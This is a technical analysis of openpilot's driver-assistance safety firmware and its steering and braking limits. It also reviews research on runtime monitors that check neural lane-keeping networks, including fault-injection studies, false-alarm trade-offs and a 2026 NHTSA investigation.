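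The car's steering unit also limits the torque that driver assistance messages can request, usually according to speed. Comma.ai uses only these messages and tells developers to do the same. This second limit matters because the panda is not a level D component. According to the NHTSA study, a torque limit would need to be level D if the rest of the software relies on it.

Some cars accept a steering angle instead of a torque. A fixed limit on the angle would work badly because the same angle has a much stronger effect at high speed. A wheel position that holds a car on a 300 m radius produces a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² at 30 m/s but only 0.33 m/s² at 10 m/s. In 2025, comma.ai redesigned this check to apply the same limits on lateral acceleration, and on how quickly it may build up, at every speed. *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced the new rule for Tesla cars, and its release notes announce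 it for certain Toyota, Ford and Nissan models. The rule depends on an accurate speed signal. The firmware for Ford cars therefore compares two speed readings and allows them to differ by at most 2 m/s. This comparison would expose the corrupted speed signal in the NHTSA study's example as long as the interference affected only one of the readings.

### What happens when a check fails

If a command breaks a limit, the firmware blocks it rather than trimming it to the permitted value. The firmware has no path of its own from which to calculate a better command. Blocked commands should be rare in normal use, because the main software applies limits before it sends anything. If the network suddenly plans a swerve, the main software reduces the request to the strongest one allowed, the command passes the panda's check, and the car begins to swerve at the permitted rate. The check therefore acts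 mainly on errors in the software between the network and the car. An error in the network usually triggers no violation, so the firmware has no basis for alerting the driver.

The panda also monitors a regular signal, or heartbeat, from the main software. The *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* describes how the heartbeat stops if the program crashes or a cable comes loose, and the panda then stops transmitting. This ends steering support. But openpilot's alerts come from the main computer, so a crash that ends steering support may also prevent the warning. The driver would then have to rely on the car's dashboard or feel the change in the wheel. The NHTSA study calls this hazard unexpected loss.

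Comma.ai holds the firmware to stricter standards than most of its code. Each supported car variant has its own tests, and every line of the safety code must run in at least one of them. An automatic tool checks the code against MISRA C:2012, a set of programming rules for safety-related software. Such testing is practical because the safety rules are short and explicit, and no comparable procedure exists for a driving network. Full coverage shows only that every line has run, not that a limit is low enough for a particular driver in a particular lane.

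### One metre in 0.9 seconds

One of the two main safety requirements in *Safety* is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. A footnote specifies that at maximum actuation, the car takes 0.9 seconds to deviate sideways by 1 m. The company derives this figure from industry standards, chiefly ISO 11270, *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), which covers lane keeping. That standard caps the lateral acceleration a system may cause at 3 m/s² and recommends limiting jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to an average of 5 m/s³ over half a second.

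Without the limit on jerk, the formula for constant acceleration, y = ½ · a · t², gives 0.82 seconds for 1 m at 3 m/s². The real time is longer because the acceleration has to build up first. If it rises steadily at 5 m/s³, it takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s². By then the car has moved 5 · 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 m and is drifting at 0.9 m/s. It needs another 0.5 seconds for the remaining 0.82 m, so the total is 1.10 seconds.

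The company's figure lies between these two results, probably because of the averaging. The acceleration may increase by 5 · 0.5 = 2.5 m/s² over any half second, but the whole increase may come at the beginning. In the fastest case this permits, the car accelerates at 2.5 m/s² for half a second and at 3 m/s² after that. It reaches 1 m after 0.88 seconds, which rounds to 0.9. The published number therefore matches the worst case under the standard, and a steady build-up would give the driver about 0.2 seconds more.

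After 0.88 seconds the car is moving sideways at 2.4 m/s and still accelerating, so the figure does not guarantee that it stays within 1 m. If it started in the middle of a 3.7 m lane, it crossed the line at 0.84 seconds. The next table continues the same worst case on a straight road until the driver starts to correct.

| Correction begins after | Sideways movement by then | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
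| 0.5 s | 0.3 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.7 s | 0.6 m | 1.9 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 1.3 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 3.1 m | 4.3 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 8.8 m | 7.3 m/s |

A driver who responds after 0.7 seconds and steers back at 3 m/s² needs a further 0.6 m to stop the drift. The car ends up about 0.3 m over the line, which is often survivable if the next lane is empty. The last row uses the average reaction time from *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the literature and government guidelines. After that delay, the car has crossed more than two lanes. For the limit to work as the company intends, the driver has to respond in well under a second.

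Hands on the wheel make such a response more likely, since the driver can feel the torque and resist it before the car has moved far. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* describes a closed-track test with 61 drivers, at speeds of up to 110 km/h, in which a 2015 Jeep Cherokee with a prototype Level 2 system suddenly applied a wrong steering torque. How well drivers recovered depended significantly on whether their hands were on the wheel, how large the torque was and how quickly it built up. The result supports limiting both the torque and its rate of increase, as openpilot does. It also suggests that a limit suitable for hands-on driving may be too high for hands-free driving.

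### When the steering stops in a bend

Blocking a command makes sense only if a car without steering support is in no immediate danger. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* defends the design by arguing that at Level 2, "doing nothing is always a safe option". Drivers may rely on the system not to jerk the wheel or keep acting after they brake, but they must never rely on it to take or maintain an action.

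On a straight road this is reasonable. A car in the middle of a 3.7 m lane, travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and pointing half a degree off course, takes 3.4 seconds to reach the line. An attentive driver can easily correct the steering in that time.

The driver has much less time to react when the system releases the steering in a curve, as in the earlier example. At 30 m/s in a curve of 500 m radius, a car that stops turning accelerates outward relative to the lane at 30²/500 = 1.8 m/s². It covers the 0.9 m to the line in about 1.0 second if the road is flat, the wheels straighten at once and the driver does nothing.

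A gradual release would give the driver more time. If the turning force fades evenly over one second, the car reaches the line after about 1.5 seconds. A two-second fade extends this to about 1.8 seconds. ISO requires a smooth fade-out when a lane keeping system goes from active to stand-by. Firmware that can only pass or block commands cannot fade the force, so the main software or the car's steering unit has to do it. If the main software crashes, only the steering unit can.

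The word "always" is therefore too strong. The company can fairly claim that doing nothing is safe when the driver is watching the road and ready to steer. The NHTSA study attaches the same condition to immediate shutdown. There is also a good argument for the company's choice, because the panda would have no view of the road if it kept steering after the main computer failed. A safer response would need a stored path or a second system that can find the lane, and a small microcontroller can't replace either.

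Because of the same principle, the rules do not detect when the network steers too little. If the network fails to detect a bend and plans a straight path, its commands are small and smooth, so they satisfy every upper limit. The firmware has no lower limit because it has no information about how much steering the road requires. Of the five hazards in the NHTSA study, the rules address excessive steering and the part of improper transition in which the system does not release control, but not insufficient steering.

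### A wrong path within the limits

In the same blog post, Comma.ai also claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. It invites developers to change the networks, the controls and even the sensors, as long as they leave the panda code and driver monitoring alone. More recent rules in *Safety* are stricter. Anyone who distributes a modified version, or fork, must not weaken driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation. A fork that changes the safety code must still pass the full set of safety tests and may not use the openpilot name. Comma.ai bans violators from its servers, but the modified software can still drive a car.

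The claim is correct if functional safety means enforcing the limits. The panda enforces the same maximum torque whether the network is good, bad or replaced by a random number generator. This independence is valuable, and few other protections around a learned driving function are as easy to verify.

Safe lane keeping requires more than that, because the panda's rules cannot distinguish a wrong steering command from a correct one when both are within the limits. Suppose the network misreads a seam in the pavement on a straight road and steers left with a lateral acceleration of 0.5 m/s², one sixth of the permitted maximum. The car reaches the line in 1.9 seconds without breaking a rule. At 30 m/s, the same command would be correct in a bend with a radius of 1,800 m.

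Lower limits would catch more errors but make the system less useful. With a maximum of 3 m/s², a car at 30 m/s can follow a curve with a radius of 300 m. With a maximum of 1 m/s², it could follow nothing tighter than 900 m, and the system would have to hand steering back to the driver in many ordinary bends. The lower limit would still not catch the error of 0.5 m/s².

A hardware fault can produce the same kind of wrong path. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) presents a method for flipping single bits in the stored numbers of an older openpilot network. The method searches for the bits and moments where a flip would do the most harm, then runs openpilot in a simulator for 60 seconds and records collisions and lane departures. An engineer would class the bit flip as a fault and the misread seam as an insufficiency,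 but the panda's firmware treats them the same way. It checks only the command and passes it if it is within the limits.

Driver monitoring, the other protection that the company tells developers to leave alone, relies on a third neural network, which estimates the driver's head position, gaze and eye opening from a camera image and can make mistakes. According to the *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, this network runs on the same graphics processor as the driving networks, so a fault in that processor could affect both. The steering limits assume that the driver will react quickly, and openpilot relies partly on this network to check that the driver is ready to do so.

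### Fault-injection experiments

Chen and colleagues ran a large set of simulations to test how much these protections achieve together. They inserted errors directly into the output of the neural network in openpilot 0.9.7, with sizes taken from earlier research on deliberate interference with camera images. The errors affected the planned curvature, the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead, or both. A simulated car travelled at 50 mph (80 km/h) towards a slower vehicle in six scenarios, including steady driving, sudden braking and another car cutting in. They ran each scenario 20 times for each type of error, giving 120 runs per type.

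Without any protection, every run with an injected error ended in an accident, defined as a collision or a departure from the lane. The scenarios were demanding even without injected errors. Openpilot had accidents in 12 of 120 such runs, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, particularly on a curve.

Chen and colleagues then added emergency braking, using either the network's wrong distance or a separate sensor. They also added a simulated driver who steered back to the middle of the lane 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning or after coming within 0.5 m of a line. Because the panda's checks do not run in the simulator, the researchers copied the checks' logic into a program that blocked commands outside a fixed range. The table gives the share of accidents that each combination of protections prevented.

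| Protection | Wrong curvature | Wrong curvature and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command check and independent emergency braking | 53% | 52% |
| Independent emergency braking | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking with the wrong distance | 40% | 26% |

Adding the command check made practically no difference for wrong curvature, the closest match to a lane-keeping failure. The gap between 48 and 46 percent is three runs out of 120, which chance can easily produce. The likely reason is that the inserted error, a 3 percent change in curvature, was too small to break a limit. The researchers equate this change with a steering correction of up to 10 degrees. Chen and colleagues never tested the check without the driver, so its separate effect is unknown. The performance of the real firmware is also unknown.

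The results for combined errors are harder to explain. The driver alone prevented 69 percent of accidents, but the driver and emergency braking together prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking overriding the driver's actions in their simulation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the figure was lowest, at 38 percent, with the command check and no emergency braking. The interaction between the check and the simulated driver may have made matters worse. If so, it would be worth finding out whether the same could happen with the real firmware.

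Emergency braking did surprisingly well for a system that cannot steer, because in these runs the car was closing in on a slower vehicle and the brakes often stopped it before it left the lane. On an empty road, nothing would have triggered them. In the runs where only the distance was wrong, emergency braking with its own independent sensor prevented every accident, while the same braking rule using the network's distance prevented only 19 percent.

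The driver's reaction time also mattered. When Chen and colleagues repeated the wrong-curvature runs with the driver as the only protection, a driver who reacted in 1.0 second prevented 78 percent of accidents, and one who reacted in 3.5 seconds prevented 40 percent. The decline was uneven, with 58 percent at 2.0 seconds, 48 at 2.5 and 53 at 3.0, so small differences between these figures mean little.

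Unlike real drivers, these drivers never looked away and always responded to their trigger. Their warnings may also have been too reliable. The inserted error changed the planned curvature but not the lane lines, so a lane departure warning could still work. A network that misread the lines themselves might make both the warning and the steering fail. A real driver, though, may notice an odd movement before the car is within 0.5 m of a line. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing protections within the simulation, but they don't predict how many accidents openpilot's users would avoid.

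### The 2026 investigation

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened a preliminary evaluation of comma.ai's devices after five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven. The agency is examining whether the system failed to detect or respond to stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). The investigation covers the comma three, 3X and four devices and openpilot, TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports. NHTSA intends to evaluate the system's performance and the safeguards meant to ensure safe use.

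One of the two fatal crashes occurred in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two back-seat passengers in the Toyota. Infobae reports that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by third parties. NHTSA has indicated that other crashes may also have involved modified software. Neither Comma.ai nor Hotz, who left the company's daily management in 2022 but remains one of its main owners, responded to requests for comment. Comma.ai had already warned on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair its adaptive cruise control and that the system has limits when hard braking is necessary.

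These crashes concern speed control more than lane keeping, but they expose the same gap in the firmware. If the network does not recognise a stationary car, openpilot sends no braking command, which breaks none of the firmware's limits. The limits can also prevent openpilot from stopping in time when the network recognises a car late. Chen and colleagues describe the panda's rules as restricting braking to 3.5 m/s². From 30 m/s, a car needs about 130 m to stop at that rate, so openpilot cannot brake in time to avoid a stationary car that it recognises at 100 m. The driver or a separate emergency braking system has to intervene. On some cars, the factory emergency braking does not work while openpilot is in use, but it remains available in the Tesla version.

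Nobody has yet established what caused the five crashes. Carscoops reports that, according to NHTSA, the system was "powered on or engaged" at the time, so it is unclear whether openpilot was controlling every car. Investigators also have to determine which hardware and software each car was using. This is particularly important for the Louisiana crash, because a fork can change the driving network, the driver monitoring or the firmware, and each change would point to a different cause. The investigation appears to be still at its first stage, since none of the ten newest cases on NHTSA's list as of early December, opened between 23 October and 19 November, moves it to a later stage.

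## Experiments with monitors that watch a lane-keeping network

Actuator limits such as openpilot's block abrupt commands whatever their cause, but they allow a gentle turn toward the wrong line. To catch that turn, a monitor has to check the network's interpretation of the road without having the correct one to compare it with. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four alternatives. A monitor can compare the network's output with another sensor's data, with general knowledge such as the laws of motion, or with the network's own earlier outputs. It can also compare the network's internal values with those that the training images produced. All four methods detect inconsistencies, so a wrong lane estimate raises no alarm if the comparison shows none.

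Most experiments on lane keeping itself date from 2018 to 2024 and use small networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine larger driving systems and often count collisions or planning errors instead of lane departures, so their figures apply to lane keeping only indirectly.

### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check tests whether an output fits simple facts about roads and cars. Suppose the software estimates the car's distance y from the lane center, its heading ψ relative to the lane and the curvature κ of the road. Other sensors measure the speed v and the yaw rate ω, which is how fast the car turns. For small angles, these values must satisfy two equations:

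dy/dt = v · ψ

dψ/dt = ω − v · κ

At 30 m/s with a heading one degree off, y changes by about 5 cm between two images taken 0.1 seconds apart. If the estimate jumps by 50 cm, the car cannot have moved that far, and a simple program can reject the new value. The second equation can reveal a frozen camera image. If the image freezes on a straight road and the car then starts to turn, the estimated heading stays constant when it should change with the yaw rate.

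However, the equations do not reveal a bend that the network fails to detect. If the network's output still indicates a straight road and a centered car, the controller steers straight ahead, so the yaw rate is zero and both equations hold. A map can reveal this mistake because it contains the bend, but ordinary satellite positioning is too coarse to show where in its lane the car is.

| Check | Detects | Misses | Independence from the network |
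|---|---|---|---|
| Lane width | One line lost or confused with another | Both lines shifted the same way | Low: uses only the network's output |
| Continuity over time | Sudden jumps | Slow drift, or an error present from the start | Low: uses only the network's output |
| Yaw rate and speed | A lane estimate that moves differently from the car | A wrong path that the car is already following | Partial: separate motion sensors, same lane estimate |
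| Map | A missed or invented bend | A wrong position in the lane, or a road that has changed | High, if positioning does not use the camera |

A monitor with a strict limit on lane width also raises false alarms where real lanes split or merge, because their width changes within seconds. Lane keeping already has trouble in these places.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a monitor that checks a perception network against rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for how signals may behave over time. In 100 difficult scenarios, the network failed silently 31 times, and FAME caught 29 of these failures. The rules covered the confidence and consistency of detections, and the two missed failures violated neither kind of rule. The paper attributes the misses to a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor.

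FAME raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, from which *Taming Silent Failures* concludes with 95 percent confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6 percent per scenario. This is a weak guarantee for daily driving, because it would allow about two false alarms an hour if each scenario lasted one minute. Rules about confidence, like the 0.80 threshold described earlier, also fail when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong output.

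### Physical models of the car

A physical model allows a stricter check because it predicts what the sensors should measure next. Suppose a car is 39 to 41 m behind another and closing at 1.9 to 2.1 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the gap must be between 38.79 and 40.81 m. A reading of 43 m would point to a faulty sensor.

Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, automated this reasoning with an interval observer, a program that calculates upper and lower bounds for the car's state at every step. They tested it on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a network with 30 hidden neurons chose the car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds.

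The observer starts from bounds on the current state and allows for the largest expected disturbance and sensor noise. It then applies the equations of motion and uses the latest measurements to keep the bounds narrow. Because the network's weights are fixed, the observer can also calculate the smallest and largest command the network could give for any input within the bounds. The calculation took 0.006 seconds on average, well within the 0.1 seconds between steps.

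Lan and colleagues then added an error of up to 0.3 m/s² to the acceleration command. The observer detected this fault because the command left its calculated bounds, while an earlier method with looser bounds missed it. The researchers also falsified the reported position of the car ahead by up to 5 m, or its speed by up to 1 m/s. In both cases the network's command stayed within its bounds, but the fault was exposed because the measured gap no longer matched the prediction.

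The observer's bounds on the command cannot reveal that a network is badly trained. The observer derives them from the network's own weights, so any dangerous command the network would give lies within them. The bounds on the car's motion do not have this weakness, but they depend on the sensors and the assumed noise. Lan and colleagues allowed a measurement error of only 0.001, in metres or metres per second, and a camera's lane estimate is much noisier. More noise widens the bounds and can hide small faults. When the bounds extend beyond the safe range, the observer cannot distinguish real danger from bounds that are too wide.

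For lane keeping, a similar model could predict the yaw rate from the steering angle and speed. It would detect when the steering motor turns further than the software commanded, without using the camera. It would not detect when the network misreads a lane line, because the car would still respond to the wrong command as the model predicts. Exact bounds on the network's command would also be much harder to calculate, because a network that reads images has far more inputs and neurons.

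### How MarMot uses altered images

A monitor can also alter the camera image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the steering, run the same network on the altered copy, and compare the two outputs. In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) built a lane-keeping monitor, MarMot, on this principle. It does not require training a second network, and only the output for the original image controls the steering.

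MarMot uses five alterations. Darkening the image, increasing the contrast, adding noise or blurring it slightly should leave the steering angle almost unchanged. Mirroring the image should reverse the angle. If the network outputs s for the original and s′ for the mirror image, the score for their disagreement is

u = |−s − s′|

Suppose positive angles mean steering right, and the network wrongly steers 2 degrees right on a straight road. If it generally pulls right, it also outputs 2 degrees for the mirror image, where −2 would be consistent. The score is the difference between these two angles, 4, so the comparison reveals the pull without requiring the correct angle, which is zero. But if the network misses a bend and outputs zero for both images, the score is zero and the car leaves the lane without an alarm.

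MarMot adds up the scores of the last ten images, giving more weight to recent ones, so a single odd image rarely causes an alarm. Ayerdi and colleagues recorded seven normal laps and set the alarm threshold 10 percent above the highest score.

MarMot counts as a non-AI monitor because its comparison is a fixed rule. However, it relies entirely on the output of the network it watches, so it misses any mistake the network makes on both images, and it may also miss errors caused by dirt on the lens. The method also needs changes for a network with memory. Openpilot's steering network uses the last two seconds of images, so a monitor would have to keep a separate mirrored history. The altered image must also show a road that the network is meant to handle. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which makes little difference on an empty test track but could matter on a busy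 road.

### Tests on a small rover and in a simulator

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a LeoRover, a small four-wheeled robot that follows a road marked with colored tape on a laboratory floor. It takes about 10 images a second and drives at up to 0.4 m/s. Its network had completed 30 laps of each of two test circuits without leaving the road. The researchers then caused failures in three ways:

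- They applied filters such as fog, blur or noise to the camera image, in 52 recordings per circuit.
- They changed the surroundings, for instance by covering a line, shining a flashlight or adding a fork in the road, in nine recordings per circuit.
- They replaced the network with a badly trained one, in 30 recordings per circuit. These networks had learned from wrong steering angles or noisy images, or with an unsuitable learning rate.

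Every recording ended with both front wheels over the line. An alarm at any time before that counted as a detection.

The experiments compared MarMot with three monitors that use additional training or repeated runs of a network. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced the first, SelfOracle. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is good for images like those in training, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar scene. The second, an ensemble, trains ten driving networks and measures how much their steering angles differ. The third, MC Dropout, runs one network 16 times with a random selection of neurons switched off and measures the spread of the outputs.

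The table gives the share of failures each monitor detected on the rover, with a slash separating the results for the two circuits. The last column gives the share of normal laps with a false alarm.

| Monitor | Filtered images | Changed surroundings | Badly trained network | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror image | 35% / 65% | 44% / 56% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 10% |
| MarMot, darker image | 15% / 33% | 33% / 33% | 83% / 83% | 0% / 0% |
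| SelfOracle, best version | 17% / 27% | 18% / 11% | 12% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
| Ensemble | 31% / 37% | 11% / 11% | 53% / 33% | 7% / 3% |
| MC Dropout | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 33% | 0% / 0% |

The mirror-image monitor detected every badly trained network. SelfOracle did poorly here because it examines only the camera image, which looks normal until the rover starts to drive badly. When the surroundings changed, the mirror-image monitor caught four of nine failures on one circuit and five of nine on the other. It did better than the other monitors, but the samples are tiny, and it missed half the failures overall.

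The ranking changed in the simulator, where a network called DAVE-2 drove through fog, rain, snow and darkness. The best version of SelfOracle detected all 65 departures from the road in these conditions, while MarMot's mirror-image test detected 54 percent. For badly trained networks, MarMot's contrast test detected the most, 88 percent of 180 departures, and SelfOracle detected 79 percent. These three monitors each gave false alarms on nearly a fifth of the normal laps. MarMot's noise test gave none, but it detected only 34 percent of the weather-related departures and 64 percent of those due to bad training.

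Mirroring the image was the best alteration for the rover but one of the weakest for badly trained networks in the simulator. A manufacturer would therefore have to test which alterations work for its own network, and repeat the tests whenever it retrains it.

### Alarms without a failure, and the warning time

A vehicle can stay in its lane even when the network produces an odd output. Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded laps that the rover completed despite milder disturbances. The mirror-image check still raised an alarm in 50 percent of the laps with filtered images on one circuit and 8 percent on the other. With slightly defective networks, the figures were 53 and 23 percent. In a car, each such alarm would return the steering to the driver when lane keeping could have continued.

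A higher threshold would solve this for the defective networks, because those that left the road had consistently higher scores than those that stayed on it. No threshold would have worked well for filtered images on the first circuit, because the mirror test did worse than chance there at telling harmful filters from harmless ones.

How early the alarms came depended on the cause of the failure. On average, the rover left the road five to seven seconds after a filter started, and detection fell sharply when the researchers required a warning one or two seconds in advance. Badly trained networks drove for 20 to 40 seconds before failing, and MarMot's results for them hardly changed even when the required warning time was four seconds. This is partly because the defect was present from the first image, so an early alarm shows that the network is defective without predicting when the car will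 leave the lane.

These times do not apply to a real car. The rover covers 80 cm in two seconds, while a car at 108 km/h covers 60 m and can leave its lane within one to three seconds of an error. Computing time also matters. On the rover's own computer, most of MarMot's alterations took less than the 0.1 seconds between images, but the noise test took 0.169 seconds and MC Dropout took 0.175 seconds.

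Ayerdi and colleagues discussed another learned monitor, ThirdEye, but did not test it. ThirdEye computes an attention map, which shows the parts of the image that most influence the steering, and checks it for unusual patterns. They considered it too computationally demanding for small onboard computers because each map requires running the network several times.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared ensembles and MC Dropout with SelfOracle and ThirdEye. In more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures, ensembles and MC Dropout detected 6 to 15 percent more failures than the other two monitors. The ensemble detected most failures without any false alarm. Ayerdi and colleagues used simulator recordings from the same earlier dataset and found the opposite ranking, with the ensemble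 detecting only 26 percent of weather failures and SelfOracle all of them. Different thresholds cannot fully explain the disagreement, since SelfOracle also scored higher on a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The training of each monitor and the rules for counting detections probably matter as much as the principle behind the monitor, so a single detection rate is a poor guide to how it would perform in another car.

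### Records of neuron activity

A monitor can also check activity inside the network. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each training image that the network classified correctly. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the current on-off pattern differs from every recorded one by more than a chosen number of neurons. In their illustration, a network misclassifies a scooter as a car, and the monitor flags the decision because no correctly classified car in training produced that pattern.

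Permitting a larger difference reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more errors. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19 percent of the test images. With no difference allowed, the monitor flagged 7.66 percent of all images, and 10.7 percent of those were real errors, so it caught about 69 percent of the errors. With a difference of two neurons allowed, it flagged only 0.6 percent of images, and 31.7 percent of those were real errors, but it caught only about 16 percent of the errors.

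Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because an alarm always means that no stored pattern is close to the current one. This guarantee covers only similarity to the training data, so the monitor can still raise false alarms and miss wrong outputs. The comparison is a simple lookup, but it uses the network's internal values and training images, so the monitor has little independence from the network. If the network learned in training to treat tar seams as lane lines, the stored patterns include that mistake as normal behaviour.

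*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports a test of the method at the car supplier DENSO, on a network that plotted a path around a laboratory race track. Small changes in daylight caused many false alarms, and Cheng considered a rate of around 1 percent unacceptable for automated driving. He therefore calculated how far each neuron's value could move if the input changed slightly, and widened the stored patterns accordingly. This cut false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 percent, and the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other versions of the monitor gave no false alarms but rarely gave correct ones.

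More recent work suggests that a monitor may not need the network's internal values. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared monitors with and without access to them, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance level. For LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes, a monitor that used internal values reached 0.780 and one that used only the outputs reached 0.825. For VAD, a network that plans the car's path, a monitor that used internal values reached 0.868 and one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.

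This helps independent monitoring, since a carmaker can check outputs without access to a supplier's network. Hand-written rules may not reach the same values, however. Advani compared sources of information, and turning outputs into a reliable score may still require training.

### Detection delay and false alarms

Even a low false alarm rate per image produces many alarms, because a monitor that checks 10 images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. The driver would get 360 false alarms an hour at a rate of 1 percent, and 45 at the 0.125 percent rate from the race track.

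The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious images in a row. If errors in successive images are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, and the false alarm rate falls to 0.036 an hour, or about one in 28 hours of driving. The third image arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, so the delay seems acceptable.

But 0.2 seconds is the delay only if the monitor recognizes every bad image. If it recognizes each one with a probability p, independently of the others, the average number of images needed for three detections in a row is

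(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) · p³)

For p = 0.8 this is 4.8 images, so the alarm comes on average 0.38 seconds after the first bad image. For p = 0.5 it is 14 images, or 1.3 seconds. A monitor that reacted to single images would take 0.1 seconds on average at p = 0.5. Waiting therefore adds the most delay when the monitor is weakest. The car in the earlier example, one degree off course, had only 1.7 seconds before it reached the line.

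The larger problem is that errors in successive images are not independent. At 30 m/s, a car moves 3 m between images, and a shadow, a wet patch or low sun stays in view for many images. The network and the monitor do not change between images, so nearly identical images usually produce nearly identical errors.

Suppose, as a simple model, that 1 percent of images still give a false alarm, but that after one false alarm the next image gives another with a probability of 90 percent. The 360 suspicious images an hour then form 36 runs with an average length of ten images. Of these runs, 81 percent last for at least three images, so the rule of three leaves about 29 false alarms an hour, roughly 800 times the figure for independent errors.

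| Suspicious images required | Added delay | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, 90 percent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | about 360 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.036 | 29 |
| 35 | 3.4 s | practically none | 1 |
| 67 | 6.6 s | practically none | 0.034 |

When errors repeat, reaching the expected 0.036 an hour requires a delay of 6.6 seconds, and by then the car may be far outside its lane. The 90 percent figure is an assumption, and a manufacturer would have to measure the real value on many roads. Because the errors depend on the scene, adding a second check that fails in different scenes helps more than waiting longer. For example, low sun may disturb the camera for several seconds but does not affect a map or a yaw-rate sensor.

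Stocco and Calzana avoided part of this problem by counting alarms in windows of about three seconds instead of single images. They ran 72 simulations with three driving networks and set the threshold of their monitor, SelfOracle, from the reconstruction errors in normal driving. At a looser threshold, SelfOracle gave an alarm for 77 percent of departures and collisions, in a window ending at least four seconds before the event. It gave a false alarm in 4.6 percent of normal windows, or up to about 55 an hour. A stricter threshold reduced this to 0.2 percent, about two an hour, but detection fell to 56 percent. The paper's introduction reports the 77 percent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but the detailed results do not support that combination.

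An alarm several seconds before a lane departure may have reflected heavy rain in general rather than the coming error, because the simulated weather steadily worsened and improved during each run. In bad weather that the car handled without trouble, the looser threshold gave false alarms in 12 percent of windows.

Newer monitors still have the same trade-off. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor to predict collisions of the Baidu Apollo driving system in a simulator. The monitor uses data from several parts of the driving software and learns from new scenarios that target its previous mistakes. The median warning time was 2.8 to 4.2 seconds, and each decision took 2.5 milliseconds. These warning times would be useful to many drivers, but they depend on accepting a false-positive rate of 5 percent per frame. At 10 frames a second, that would be 1,800 wrongly flagged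 frames an hour before any filtering.

A long warning time is useful only if someone can act on the warning. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested this for a simulated vehicle with a conventional planning program. It repeated 85 scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and 82 of the collisions no longer happened. The study did not compare this with braking at times without an alarm, so part of the benefit may come from braking itself rather than from the alarm's timing. Lane-keeping experiments would need a similar test in which a driver takes over the steering at the alarm, because braking alone does not keep a car in its lane through a bend.

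### Rules or learned monitors

The main argument for a learned monitor is that nobody can list every situation in which a network might fail. SelfOracle learns what normal driving looks like and reacts when the image differs, so it needs no rule about fog. It caught every weather failure in the MarMot simulations this way. FAME missed two failures because a fixed rule detects only what its author anticipated.

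A learned monitor is also a network, so it too can fail in unexpected ways. The version of SelfOracle that caught every weather failure in the simulator caught only about 10 percent of the failures from filtered images or changed surroundings on the rover. Another version was the weakest in Stocco and Calzana's simulations but the best on the rover. A manufacturer could not have predicted these results by reading the monitor's code, but it can work out in advance that a lane-width check will miss an error that shifts both lines together.

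Shared training data are another concern. As Grewal and colleagues point out, developers usually train an autoencoder on the same images as the driving network, so the same scenes tend to be familiar to both. If those images contain many faded lines with wrong labels, the driving network learns the wrong response and the autoencoder learns to treat faded lines as normal.

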